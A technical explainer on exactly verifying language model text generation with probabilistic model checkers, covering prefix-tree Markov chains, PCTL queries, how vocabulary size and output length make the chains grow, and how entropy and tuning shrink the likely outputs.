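# Explicit-state probabilistic model checking of language models: how vocabulary size and output length limit it

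## How text generation is turned into a Markov chain

Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability that a random process satisfies a formally stated property. An engineer describes the process as a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and writes the property in a logical notation. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability from the whole description, without trial runs. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, date the first algorithms to about thirty years before their paper. Communication protocols and distributed algorithms are the classic subjects, because they often rely on random choices.

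Text generation with a language model is also a random process. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software around it picks a piece at random according to those probabilities. So in principle a model checker can compute exactly how likely a given prompt is to lead to an insult or a copied sentence. In practice the number of possible partial outputs multiplies with every piece, and most of the effort goes into keeping that number down. In September 2025, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb reported what was, to their knowledge, the first such check of language model text generation, in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. Their tool, LLMChecker, keeps only the most likely pieces at each step.

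### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model generates text by starting from a prompt and appending one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a symbol. The model can output only the tokens in its vocabulary, a fixed set of V tokens, where V is usually tens of thousands or more. The output length L is the maximum number of generated tokens that a verification covers.

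One run of the model on one text is a forward pass. It returns V probabilities that sum to 1, one for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt x and everything generated before it:

P(y₁ … y_L | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_L | x, y₁ … y_{L−1})

The temperature setting, T, sharpens or flattens these probabilities. The model computes a raw score zᵢ for every token, and the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. At T = 1, the model's distribution is unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and as T approaches 0 only the most likely one remains, which is greedy decoding. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, note that any fixed temperature gives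 a probability distribution at each step, so the method works at all of them. However, each temperature gives a different chain, so a result for one does not carry over to another.

### Why the state is the whole partial output

A discrete-time Markov chain consists of a finite set of states, one of them the initial state, and a table that gives for every pair of states the probability of moving from the first to the second in one step. The probabilities out of each state sum to 1. Labels mark the states where some statement of interest is true. What makes the chain a Markov chain is that the next step depends on the current state alone. In the notation of Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, with Xₙ for the state at step n:

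P(Xₙ₊₁ = x | Xₙ, …, X₁) = P(Xₙ₊₁ = x | Xₙ)

The next step of a Markov chain depends only on its current state, so the state must hold all the tokens the language model reads. Using only the last token would give just V states, but a model gives different next-token distributions after "river bank" and "savings bank", and a single state for "bank" could not represent both. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) describes a model that reads a window of K tokens as a K-order chain, meaning that its next step depends on the last K tokens, and shows that it becomes an ordinary first-order chain once the state holds the entire window. Zekri and colleagues construct this first-order chain for any such model. Its states are all token sequences up to the length of the window, and when the window is full, the oldest token drops out as a new one is added. For a toy model with two tokens and a window of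 three, they write out the full chain, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states.

A verification that starts from one prompt needs only the sequences the model can reach from that prompt within L tokens. The state is then the prompt plus whatever the model has generated so far, which is also how Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, set it up. As long as prompt and output fit into the window together, no token ever drops out. Every step makes the text one token longer, and only one route leads to any given state. The chain is therefore a tree, the prefix tree. (Token sequences that differ but happen to spell the same text are still separate states.)

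The probabilities out of every state must sum to 1, including at the ends of the tree. A partial output that has reached length L, or that ends in the model's stop token, therefore moves to itself with probability 1. Such a state is called absorbing. The chain is still acyclic despite these loops, because *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) counts a chain as acyclic if no two different states can each reach the other.

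The labels also require the history. Whether an output has contained a forbidden word so far depends on all of its tokens, not just the last one.

### Writing the property down

The labels come from an oracle, which is any program or classifier that evaluates a text. In LLMChecker the oracle returns a whole number, such as a count of gendered terms or a sentiment score from −100 to 100. For each partial output, the chain stores this number, the step and a unique identifier, but not the text itself. Without the identifier, two different texts with the same score at the same step would be treated as one state.

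The property is a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL for short. Its central operator is P, for probability, and the two path operators that matter most for language models are F, "eventually", and G, "always":

- `P=? [ F "error" ]` asks for the probability that the chain ever enters a state with the label "error". This is a reachability probability.
- `P=? [ G "polite" ]` asks for the probability that every state along the way has the label "polite".

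Strictly speaking, a PCTL formula is either true or false, as Katoen (2018) explains in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. For example, `P>0.5 [ F "error" ]` compares the probability with a threshold. The `P=?` form, which returns the probability, is an extension offered by the model checker PRISM. PRISM's *The P operator* also lists step-bounded versions such as `F<=7`. On a prefix tree of depth L, the bound L changes nothing, because after L steps the chain only repeats its last state. G can be computed using F, since the probability of "always polite" is 1 minus the probability of "eventually not polite".

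The operator F counts an output as soon as any partial output leading to it has the label. This is harmless for a label like "contains the word w", since a text that contains w still contains it after more tokens are added. But a sentiment score can rise above a threshold at the third token and fall back below it at the fourth, and F still counts that output. Gross and colleagues asked whether sentiment reached 30 at any point within four tokens. For copyright, they required similarity above 90 and step = 5 in the same state, which restricts the query to full-length outputs. Readers can check the formula to see which kind of query produced a reported probability.

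### Three tokens, two steps

For example, a model with three tokens, a, b and c, and L = 2 has a prefix tree with 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 states. The property to check is `P=? [ F "has_b" ]`, the probability that b appears in the output. The probabilities for the first token are 0.7 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.1 for c. After a, they are 0.8 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.1 for c. After c, they are 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c. The distribution after b doesn't matter, because b has already appeared.

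The model checker works from the ends of the tree towards the root and gives every state s a value v(s), the probability that b has appeared by the end if generation has got as far as s:

- v(s) = 1 if s already contains b;
- v(s) = 0 if s is absorbing and does not contain b;
- otherwise v(s) is the sum, over the possible next states s′, of P(s, s′) · v(s′).

| Partial output | Contains b | Probability of reaching it | Value v |
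|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | 1 | 0.30 |
| a | no | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| b | yes | 0.20 | 1 |
| c | no | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| aa | no | 0.56 | 0 |
| ab | yes | 0.07 | 1 |
| ac | no | 0.07 | 0 |
| ba, bb, bc | yes | 0.20 together | 1 each |
| ca | no | 0.05 | 0 |
| cb | yes | 0.03 | 1 |
| cc | no | 0.02 | 0 |

The value of a is 0.8 · 0 + 0.1 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.1. The same calculation gives c the value 0.3, and b has the value 1 whatever comes after it. The value at the root is therefore 0.7 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.07 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.30. The complementary query, `P=? [ G !"has_b" ]`, returns 0.70, which matches the total probability of the four outputs without b in the table.

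Lowering the same model's temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales each distribution to sum to 1, so the probabilities at the first step become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The probability that b appears falls from 0.30 to about 0.09.

This backward pass uses each transition once, for one multiplication and one addition, so it takes time linear in the number of transitions. In a tree, every state except the root has exactly one incoming transition (ignoring self-loops), and Kapoor and colleagues accordingly give the time as linear in the number of states. Chains with cycles are harder because a state's value can depend on itself, so the values must be found by solving a system of linear equations. According to Katoen, direct methods for this take time cubic in the number of undecided states.

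Model checkers often use iterative approximations instead, and the usual rule for when to stop iterating does not guarantee the precision it appears to. On 96 varied benchmark problems, Hensel and colleagues found that Storm's default engine returned four answers off by more than one part in a thousand, because of imprecise arithmetic or methods without a guarantee. Exact rational arithmetic produced no wrong answers but solved only 43 of the problems. A prefix tree needs no iteration, so its results are exact apart from ordinary floating-point rounding, provided that the chain contains the whole tree.

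### Explicit-state and symbolic checking

PRISM and Storm are the two model checkers that work on language models has used so far. Both read chains in the PRISM language, where the first step of the example is a single line:

`[] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);`

Both also offer a choice of how to store the chain in memory. Explicit-state checking stores every state and transition individually, normally as a sparse matrix, and needs memory roughly in proportion to the number of transitions with nonzero probability. Symbolic checking stores the chain as a decision diagram, a graph that keeps repeated structure only once, which can save a great deal of memory. *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska et al.) mentions symbolic computations on systems with more than 10¹⁰ states, but adds that sparse matrices are often orders of magnitude faster for the numerical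 part.

Markov chains built from language models have little of the regularity that decision diagrams exploit. According to PRISM's *Computation engines*, the fully symbolic engine often does badly when a chain contains many distinct probabilities, and the explicit engine is usually better for a model that is essentially an unstructured list of states. A prefix tree closely fits that description because nearly every transition has its own probability, given to many decimal places. Storm's *Engines* also recommends the explicit engine for asymmetrical models, but warns that building the model takes a lot of time and memory. Spieker and colleagues used PRISM's explicit engine, and Gross and colleagues used Storm, which is explicit by default.

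Explicit-state model checking tends to run out of memory before it runs out of time. In the benchmark by Hensel and colleagues, with limits of 12 gigabytes and 30 minutes, the explicit engine ran out of memory on 16 problems and out of time on three.

### What a test set cannot show

A test set usually scores one output per input, most often the greedy one. In the three-token example, greedy decoding produces aa, so a test that b is absent passes, although b appears in 30 percent of sampled outputs. Sampling more outputs makes b more likely to appear, but five samples still all miss it about one time in six, and rarer outputs need far more samples. The model checker assigns a probability to every output in the chain, including those that no test run has produced.

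Spieker and colleagues built Markov chains from a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps for machine parts, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. Trained on 15 percent of the data, the model got every plan in the held-out test set right. Yet on average, only 0.907 of the probability in the chains was on complete plans. The other 0.093 was on continuations so unlikely that the chains did not follow them to the end. This doesn't show whether those continuations would lead to good or bad plans, but a decoder that samples would follow one of them about one time in eleven, and the accuracy score of 100 percent does not reflect that.

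For one part, a version trained on just 1 percent of the data gave probability 0.0035 to a plan that began with a finishing operation, before the part had any shape to finish. This was the most likely plan that broke the rules of manufacturing order, and a hundred samples for that part would miss it about seven times in ten. Safety tests can also miss harmful outputs. Kapoor and colleagues compared four chat models that all refused harmful requests under greedy decoding, and found that the probability of a harmful continuation ranged from 0.002 to 0.211.

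Test sets still have the large advantage of covering many prompts. A prefix tree is built for a single prompt, and a probability computed on it holds only for that prompt. To draw conclusions about their planning model across its inputs, Spieker and colleagues had to build and check 37,554 separate chains, which was feasible because most had fewer than a hundred states.

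## Counting states and transitions before building the chain

Anyone planning a verification can calculate the size of the full prefix tree from V and L alone. The empty output is one state. It has V successors, each of these has V successors of its own, and so on down to depth L:

N(V, L) = 1 + V + V² + … + V^L = (V^(L+1) − 1) / (V − 1)

Each state except the root has one incoming transition, so the tree has N − 1 transitions. A program that also stores a self-loop for each of the V^L full-length outputs must store nearly twice as many.

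*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the size of the tree does not depend on the model's number of parameters. A small model and a very large one have equally large trees if they share a vocabulary.

The exponential in the temperature formula is always positive, so every token has some chance of coming next and no branch drops out for having zero probability. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) notes that a model's raw scores cannot express a probability of exactly 0 or 1, although numerical rounding sometimes produces one. Only the stop token ends a branch early, which removes about 7 percent of the last layer at V = 53 and L = 5, and almost none of it at V = 150,000.

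It helps to check which V a script uses. Qwen2.5-7B has 151,643 regular tokens but 152,064 token slots, according to *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026). At L = 2, a script that creates a successor for every slot produces about 128 million more states than one that uses only the regular tokens.

### How V and L each enlarge the tree

Nearly all states are in the last layer, which has V^L of them. Doubling V multiplies this layer by 2^L, while one more token of length multiplies it by V. At V = 32,000 and L = 5, the factors are 32 and 32,000. Doubling the vocabulary adds more states than adding a token only when 2^L exceeds V, which happens at about 15 tokens for V = 32,000 and just over 17 for V = 150,000. A full tree that deep is too large to build, so in practice an extra token adds more states than doubling the vocabulary does.

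The table gives the totals for four vocabulary sizes. The two smallest belong to the manufacturing planner and the molecule generator that Spieker and colleagues checked. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and many current models have around 150,000. The memory column leaves out the self-loops and assumes 16 bytes per transition (8 for the probability and 8 for the number of the target state).

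| V | L | States | Memory | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1 | 54 | 848 bytes | 1 |
| 53 | 2 | 2,863 | 46 kB | 54 |
| 53 | 5 | 426 million | 6.8 GB | 8.0 million |
| 2,700 | 1 | 2,701 | 43 kB | 1 |
| 2,700 | 2 | 7.3 million | 117 MB | 2,701 |
| 2,700 | 5 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ bytes | 5.3 × 10¹³ |
| 32,000 | 1 | 32,001 | 512 kB | 1 |
| 32,000 | 2 | 1.02 billion | 16 GB | 32,001 |
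| 32,000 | 5 | 3.4 × 10²² | 5.4 × 10²³ bytes | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 150,000 | 1 | 150,001 | 2.4 MB | 1 |
| 150,000 | 2 | 22.5 billion | 360 GB | 150,001 |
| 150,000 | 5 | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ bytes | 5.1 × 10²⁰ |

A machine with M bytes of memory can hold the full tree up to a length of roughly log(M/16) / log V, rounded down. Gross and colleagues used a server with 2 terabytes, which would hold the full tree up to L = 6 for V = 53, L = 3 for V = 2,700, and L = 2 for both larger vocabularies. At V = 150,000, doubling the memory raises the limit by only about one seventeenth of a token before rounding.

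### Forward passes and labels

The number of forward passes grows more slowly than the number of states, because each pass returns a row of V probabilities. The language model has to run only on prefixes shorter than L, once each, which takes N(V, L − 1) passes, or about V^(L−1).

V = 150,000 and L = 2 require 150,001 passes, which take two and a half minutes at a thousand per second. At L = 5, the passes would take 16 million years even at a million per second. Each pass also becomes somewhat slower as V grows, because the model computes more scores. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, a 2026 paper, enlarging the vocabulary from 65,000 to 256,000 tokens reduced generation speed on a phone chip by 37 percent.

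Unlike the language model, the oracle also has to process the last layer, which contains V^L texts. At V = 150,000 and L = 2, a classifier that handles a thousand texts per second would need 260 days to label them, compared with two and a half minutes for computing the probabilities. A simple word list is much faster. But with a slow oracle, the number of texts to label matters more than the number of forward passes.

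For some properties, the builder can leave out part of the tree. Nazeri and colleagues consider safety properties for which a harmful text stays harmful whatever comes after it. Every state below a harmful prefix then has the value 1, so the builder can skip it. The number of states this removes depends on how many prefixes are harmful. Forbidding a single token reduces the three-token example from 13 states to 10, but it removes only 150,000 of the 22.5 billion states in a tree with V = 150,000 and L = 2.

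### When two prefixes can share a state

The chain would be much smaller if many prefixes could share a state. Two prefixes of the same length can share one without affecting any result if they have the same labels and next-token probabilities, and if this remains true after every continuation up to length L.

For a single reachability query, a weaker condition is enough to merge states. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) treats two states as equivalent if the target is equally probable from both. In the three-token example, the probability of reaching the target is 0.30 from both the empty output and the output c, so these two states are equivalent. But finding this out requires calculating the probabilities, which is the work that merging was supposed to save.

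Merging works well for models with a short memory. If the next token depended only on the last one, then to check whether the token b ever appears, each state would only have to record the last token, the step, and whether b has appeared. At V = 150,000 and L = 5, that makes at most 1.5 million states instead of 7.6 × 10²⁵.

A language model's internal state is a list of real numbers computed from the whole history. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) gives this dependence on the whole history as the reason why dynamic programming, the usual way to reuse results between paths, does not apply to such models. Two different histories could in principle lead to the same numbers, but there is no reason to expect it.

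Even when a model seems unable to use the beginning of a text, an exact merge may not be possible. In Mistral 7B v0.1, each layer attends to at most 4,096 tokens. Kannekanti and colleagues hid a five-digit key in long prompts, and the model retrieved it in all 72 trials where the key was at most 4,089 tokens from the end, but in none of the 62 where it was at least 4,098 tokens away. Yet stacked layers can pass information from one window to the next, in theory across about 131,000 tokens. A key that the model cannot retrieve may therefore still change the model's probabilities slightly, and any change rules out an exact merge.

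Token sequences that spell the same text also stay separate, because the model may assign different next-token probabilities after "cat" as one token than after "c" followed by "at". The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that spell it.

The last layer is an exception. No tokens follow there, so all full-length outputs with the same label can share one state. With a yes-or-no label, each prefix of length L − 1 then needs at most two transitions instead of V. This reduces memory by a factor of roughly V, which is worth about one extra token of length, though the oracle still has to label every output first. (Later sections come to methods that merge more than this and accept an error.)

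An exponential number of paths doesn't always make model checking infeasible, however. Holtzen and colleagues consider several factories whose workers decide each day whether to strike, with a different probability at each factory. They compute the probability that all the factories strike at once within a given number of days. PRISM and Storm could not get beyond 15 factories. Rubicon, a tool that stores the set of successful paths as a decision diagram, handled more. The diagram can treat the factories one by one because they are independent, which tokens in a sentence are not.

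### Chains on a fixed context window

Zekri and colleagues build a chain whose states are entire context windows, so a single chain covers every possible prompt and does not grow with output length. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of C tokens, it has about V^C states and V^(C+1) transitions, since any token can follow any window. For GPT-3, they estimate about 10^9632 nonzero transitions.

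A prefix tree has about V^L states, where the person running the verification chooses L. The window length C is a property of the model. The tree is smaller than the window chain when L is below C, which in practice is always the case for models with windows of thousands of tokens. The window chain is better for a model with a very short memory. With V = 53 and C = 2, it has 2,862 states and about 152,000 transitions for outputs of any length, while the full tree at L = 20 has about 3 × 10³⁴ states. If the property depends on tokens that have left the window, the state must also record the relevant information about them. Recording whether "b" has appeared, for example, doubles the number of states.

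*Memory as a Markov Matrix* calls the V^C figure prohibitive and estimates that only about V · b^(C−1) of the sequences are meaningful language, where b is the small number of words that can sensibly come next. With V = 150,000, b = 10 and a window of C = 5 tokens, this would be 1.5 billion sequences. The model can still produce the other sequences, so a chain that omits them is an approximation whose accuracy depends on their total probability.

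### Larger vocabularies need fewer tokens

The comparison so far holds L fixed, but a larger vocabulary contains longer pieces of text, so the same passage takes fewer tokens, which could offset the extra branching. If a token covers β bytes on average, a passage of B bytes needs B/β tokens, and a full tree of that depth has about V^(B/β) outputs in its last layer. The two effects cancel exactly if β grows in proportion to log V.

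When vocabularies are small, enlarging them greatly reduces the number of possible outputs for a passage of fixed length. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) lists 1 byte per token for a vocabulary of 256 single bytes, 3.74 at V = 32,000, 4.16 at V = 50,257 and 4.36 at V = 128,000. For a 100-byte passage, about one short sentence, the last layer therefore has 10^241, 10^120, 10^113 and 10^117 outputs, respectively. Enlarging the vocabulary stops reducing the number of outputs somewhere around V = 50,000.

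Current models are past that point. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) lists vocabularies from 128,256 tokens for Llama 3.1 to 262,145 for Gemma 3, and *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 128,815 for DeepSeek-V3. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 use the same tokenizer as the open model gpt-oss. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 200,019 tokens. The next table combines these sizes with the English compression figures in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

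| Tokenizer | V | Bytes per token | Tokens per 100 bytes | Outputs in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 4.73 | 21.1 | 10^108.0 |
| DeepSeek | 128,815 | 4.70 | 21.3 | 10^108.7 |
| Qwen3 | 151,669 | 4.64 | 21.6 | 10^111.7 |
| gpt-oss | 200,019 | 4.79 | 20.9 | 10^110.7 |
| Trinity | about 200,000 | 4.84 | 20.7 | 10^109.5 |

Log V is 3.8 percent higher for gpt-oss than for Llama 3, but bytes per token are only 1.3 percent higher. The larger vocabulary saves a quarter of a token per 100 bytes, but the tree is still nearly 500 times as large. Qwen3 has a larger vocabulary than Llama 3 but compresses English slightly less, presumably because more of its vocabulary is for other languages.

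In other languages, a larger vocabulary can give a smaller tree. Kannekanti and colleagues counted tokens for 1,997 sentences in 15 languages, using two tokenizers with 32,000 tokens each and Qwen2.5's tokenizer, which has 151,643. The larger vocabulary gives a smaller tree only if it reduces the token count by at least 13 percent. Compared with the better of the two small vocabularies, it reduced the count by 38 to 58 percent in Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but by only 3 to 11 percent in the other ten languages. The average English sentence went from 29.3 tokens to 26.6, so the last layer of the tree grows from about 10^132 outputs to 10^138. For Arabic, the last layer shrinks from about 10^470 outputs to 10^229.

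Gubler likewise concludes that how a vocabulary is divided among languages matters more than its size. Doubling a vocabulary of V = 131,072 could still shrink the tree for a given text, but only if it made tokens more than about 6 percent longer. The multi-word tokenizer in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) kept improving up to 262,144 tokens, the largest size tried. But a tree reduced this way would still be too large to build. When only L = 2 is feasible, a larger vocabulary adds states and covers hardly any more text.

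### What complexity theory says about exact answers

A cleverer algorithm might conceivably find the exact probability without visiting the whole tree. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, give a strong reason to doubt that this is possible in general. They prove that it is #P-hard to compute the probability that an output ends at exactly a given length. #P is the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions, for instance how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula. A fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would solve all of these counting problems fast, and would imply P = NP. ("Fast" here means in polynomial time.)

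The proof turns a formula with m variables into a language model with five tokens: 0, 1, two fillers and the stop token. The model first generates m random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, which encode an assignment of the variables. It then generates the stop token if the assignment satisfies the formula and a filler otherwise. Every assignment has probability 1/2^m, so the probability of stopping at length m + 1 is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. For the formula "x₁ or x₂", three of the four assignments satisfy it, so the probability is 0.75. Multiplying the exact probability by 2^m gives the number of satisfying assignments.

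The proof needs only five tokens, so the difficulty comes from length and remains even with a small vocabulary. It also remains for simple properties, since "the output stops at step m + 1" is about as simple as a reachability query gets. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) makes the same point with the probability that a text ends in the word "love", which requires a sum over roughly V^L sequences.

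The theorem covers the worst case, and its proof uses an artificial model. A trained model might have structure that makes its probabilities easier to compute. The theorem also applies only to exact values, so it does not rule out fast estimates or bounds. But unless P = NP, no method is both exact and fast for every model whose next-token probabilities are quick to compute.

This is consistent with the backward pass taking time linear in the size of the tree. A language model is a succinct description of its chain, with a few gigabytes of weights standing for 10²⁵ states or more. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) studies succinctly described Markov chains with a counter that only increases. It shows that deciding questions about the final count is hard for PP, a class closely related to #P, but possible in PSPACE, meaning with polynomial memory and no limit on time.

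The prefix tree has the same imbalance between memory and time. A program can walk through it depth first, add up the probability of the outputs with the right label, and discard each branch when it is finished. It needs to store only the L rows of probabilities along the current path, which at V = 150,000 and L = 2 take up 2.4 megabytes instead of 360 gigabytes. But the program still has to visit all 22.5 billion outputs, it doesn't produce a chain that a model checker can use, and a new property may require a new walk.

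## How many continuations carry most of the probability

Nearly all of the 22.5 billion outputs in the tree with V = 150,000 and L = 2 have almost no chance of occurring. At most steps, a trained language model puts most of the probability on a few tokens and spreads the rest over all the others. The number of likely outputs, which depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability, is therefore a better guide than V^L to how much work model checking takes.

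### Entropy and the effective branching factor

The usual measure of this spread is entropy. For a step with token probabilities p₁, …, p_V, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_V log₂ p_V)

The entropy H is 0 if one token is certain and 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely. For n equally likely tokens, H is log₂ n, so 2^H equals n. When the probabilities are unequal, 2^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. This number is the effective branching factor. The idea predates large language models. *Grammar Specialization through Entropy Thresholds* describes the same quantity, which it calls local perplexity, as a generalized branching factor.

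The first step of the three-token example, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, has an entropy of 1.16 bits, so its effective branching factor is 2.2 instead of 3.

The vocabulary size V sets only an upper bound on H, log₂ V, which is 15.0 bits for V = 32,000 and 17.2 bits for V = 150,000. H reaches this bound only if all tokens are equally likely. Doubling V raises the bound by one bit, but H hardly changes if the added tokens are unlikely in almost every context.

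### From one step to a whole output

The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its negative logarithm is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens. The expected value of each term is the entropy of that step. If the entropy averages H bits per step, the sum over L steps is typically near HL, so a sampled output has a probability of about 2^(−HL). Such outputs together have nearly all of the probability, so there must be about 2^(HL) of them.

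At L = 20, an entropy of 0.5 bits per token gives 2^10, or about a thousand, likely outputs. An entropy of 1.5 bits gives 2^30, or about a billion. Each additional tenth of a bit per token multiplies the number of likely outputs by four. The full tree at V = 150,000 has 3 × 10^103 outputs. If the tree branches evenly, computing the probabilities of the likely outputs takes about 2,500 forward passes at 0.5 bits and 590 million at 1.5 bits. At a thousand passes per second, the first computation takes a few seconds and the second takes about a week.

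The estimate of 2^(HL) continuations holds only if nearly all outputs have about the same total entropy over their steps. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that for a long output, −log₂ P divided by the length approaches the average entropy of that output's own steps. Their proof allows each step to depend on all earlier ones, and requires only that token probabilities are not arbitrarily close to zero. But two outputs from the same prompt can go through steps with very different entropies, so the result does not guarantee that their totals are similar.

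Suppose a prompt leads half the time to a formulaic reply with 10 bits of entropy and half the time to a story with 30 bits, and that outputs of each kind are equally likely. The total entropy is the average of 20 bits plus 1 bit for the choice between reply and story, so the formula gives 2^21, or about two million outputs. But about a thousand outputs carry half of the probability, and covering 90 percent takes about 860 million.

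The formula is a result for long outputs, so it is only approximate at 20 tokens, even when every step has the same entropy. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.89 and 0.11 at every step, the entropy is 0.5 bits per step and the formula gives 1,024 outputs at L = 20. The 1,024 likeliest outputs have 77 percent of the probability. Reaching 90 percent takes about 4,500 outputs, and 99 percent takes about 43,000. The formula gives the right order of magnitude for covering most of the probability, but verification that must cover nearly all of it needs many more outputs.

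### Measured concentration and tree size

Before building any chains, Gross and colleagues directly measured how concentrated the next-token probability is. They took 153 prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT prompts, set the temperature to 1, and computed the total probability of the k most likely next tokens, averaged over the prompts. Three tokens were enough to pass 90 percent for Google's Gemma models, but not for Llama 2.

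Their chains for the prompt "The player won because" differ in the same way. They generated five tokens and, at each step, kept the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 80 percent and a maximum of 15 tokens. The chain for Gemma-2B had 16,913 states, the one for Llama 2 7B had 188,108 and the one for Mistral 7B had 255,085. Gemma-2B has the smallest chain of the three although its vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens, is eight times as large as that of either other model. The chain for Gemma-7B had only 94 states, but the model produced no useful text for this prompt.

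Spieker and colleagues had eight versions of a planning model with a 53-token vocabulary, so they could observe the effect of concentration with the vocabulary held fixed. The version trained on 1 percent of the data had chains with 934 states on average, compared with 55 at 5 percent and 16 at 10 percent. Their molecule generator had chains of 13,150 states on average. Its vocabulary is about fifty times as large, but its task also allows far more continuations, because a part usually has one expected plan, while a prompt like "C" can begin a huge number of molecules.

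### What an average over steps hides

A model that puts an average of 90 percent of the probability on three tokens may do so every time, or it may put all the probability on three tokens in four cases out of five and only half in the fifth. Researchers find something closer to the second pattern within long outputs.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, generate over a million tokens on competition mathematics problems at temperature 1. About half of the tokens came from steps with an entropy below 0.01, where the next token was practically certain. A fifth came from steps with an entropy above 0.672, which is 0.97 bits, or about two effective choices, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. The uncertain steps were often at words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while the near-certain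 steps completed words, code or formulas. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with the 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy adding almost nothing to the total entropy.

The position of the uncertain steps strongly affects the number of forward passes needed, even though the estimate 2^(HL) depends only on the total entropy. Suppose again that 20 tokens have 10 bits of entropy, all of it in a single step with 1,024 equally likely tokens. If this is the last step, the language model needs only 20 forward passes. If it is the first, each of the 1,024 branches has to be continued separately, which takes 19,457 passes. In practice, models tend to be more uncertain early in the output, which increases the number of passes.

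### Tuning, task, position and temperature

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on several tasks. It compared base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned models, trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Alignment divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and reduced it from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output. At L = 20, halving the branching factor reduces the number of likely outputs by a factor of about a million. Most verifications cover only the first few tokens, where the reduction is largest.

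The table below shows some of their measurements and the number of outputs that 2^(HL) gives for 20 tokens. The story-writing models come from one public training pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and preference tuning trains it on pairs of better and worse ones. The science questions required step-by-step reasoning and used a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.

| Task and model | Branching factor | Bits per token | Likely outputs at L = 20 |
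|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, base model | 4.05 | 2.02 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Stories, after supervised fine-tuning | 2.35 | 1.23 | 26 million |
| Stories, after preference tuning | 2.17 | 1.12 | 5.4 million |
| Science questions, Llama 3.1 8B base | 1.35 | 0.43 | 400 |
| Science questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.31 | 0.39 | 220 |
| Science questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 0.30 | 63 |

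The values in the last column are probably too low for a real verification. The branching factors are averages over whole answers, and the first 20 tokens usually branch more. Yang and colleagues also left out the least likely tokens at each step, which together hold up to a tenth of the probability and can add a lot of entropy. For example, three tokens with probability 0.3 each and a thousand tokens that share the remaining 0.1 have an effective branching factor of 7.4. Without the thousand tokens, it is 3. The branching factors also depend on the tokenizer, so Yang and colleagues advise against comparing them between model families.

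The effect of tuning varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor for stories by 42 percent and preference tuning by 21 percent, but in the 13-billion-parameter model, preference tuning had the larger effect. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also finds that instruction tuning lowers entropy by amounts that vary with model size, with no consistent pattern across model families. Repeated tuning can raise the branching factor. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), it rose in all runs where repeated preference tuning strengthened the trait under study.

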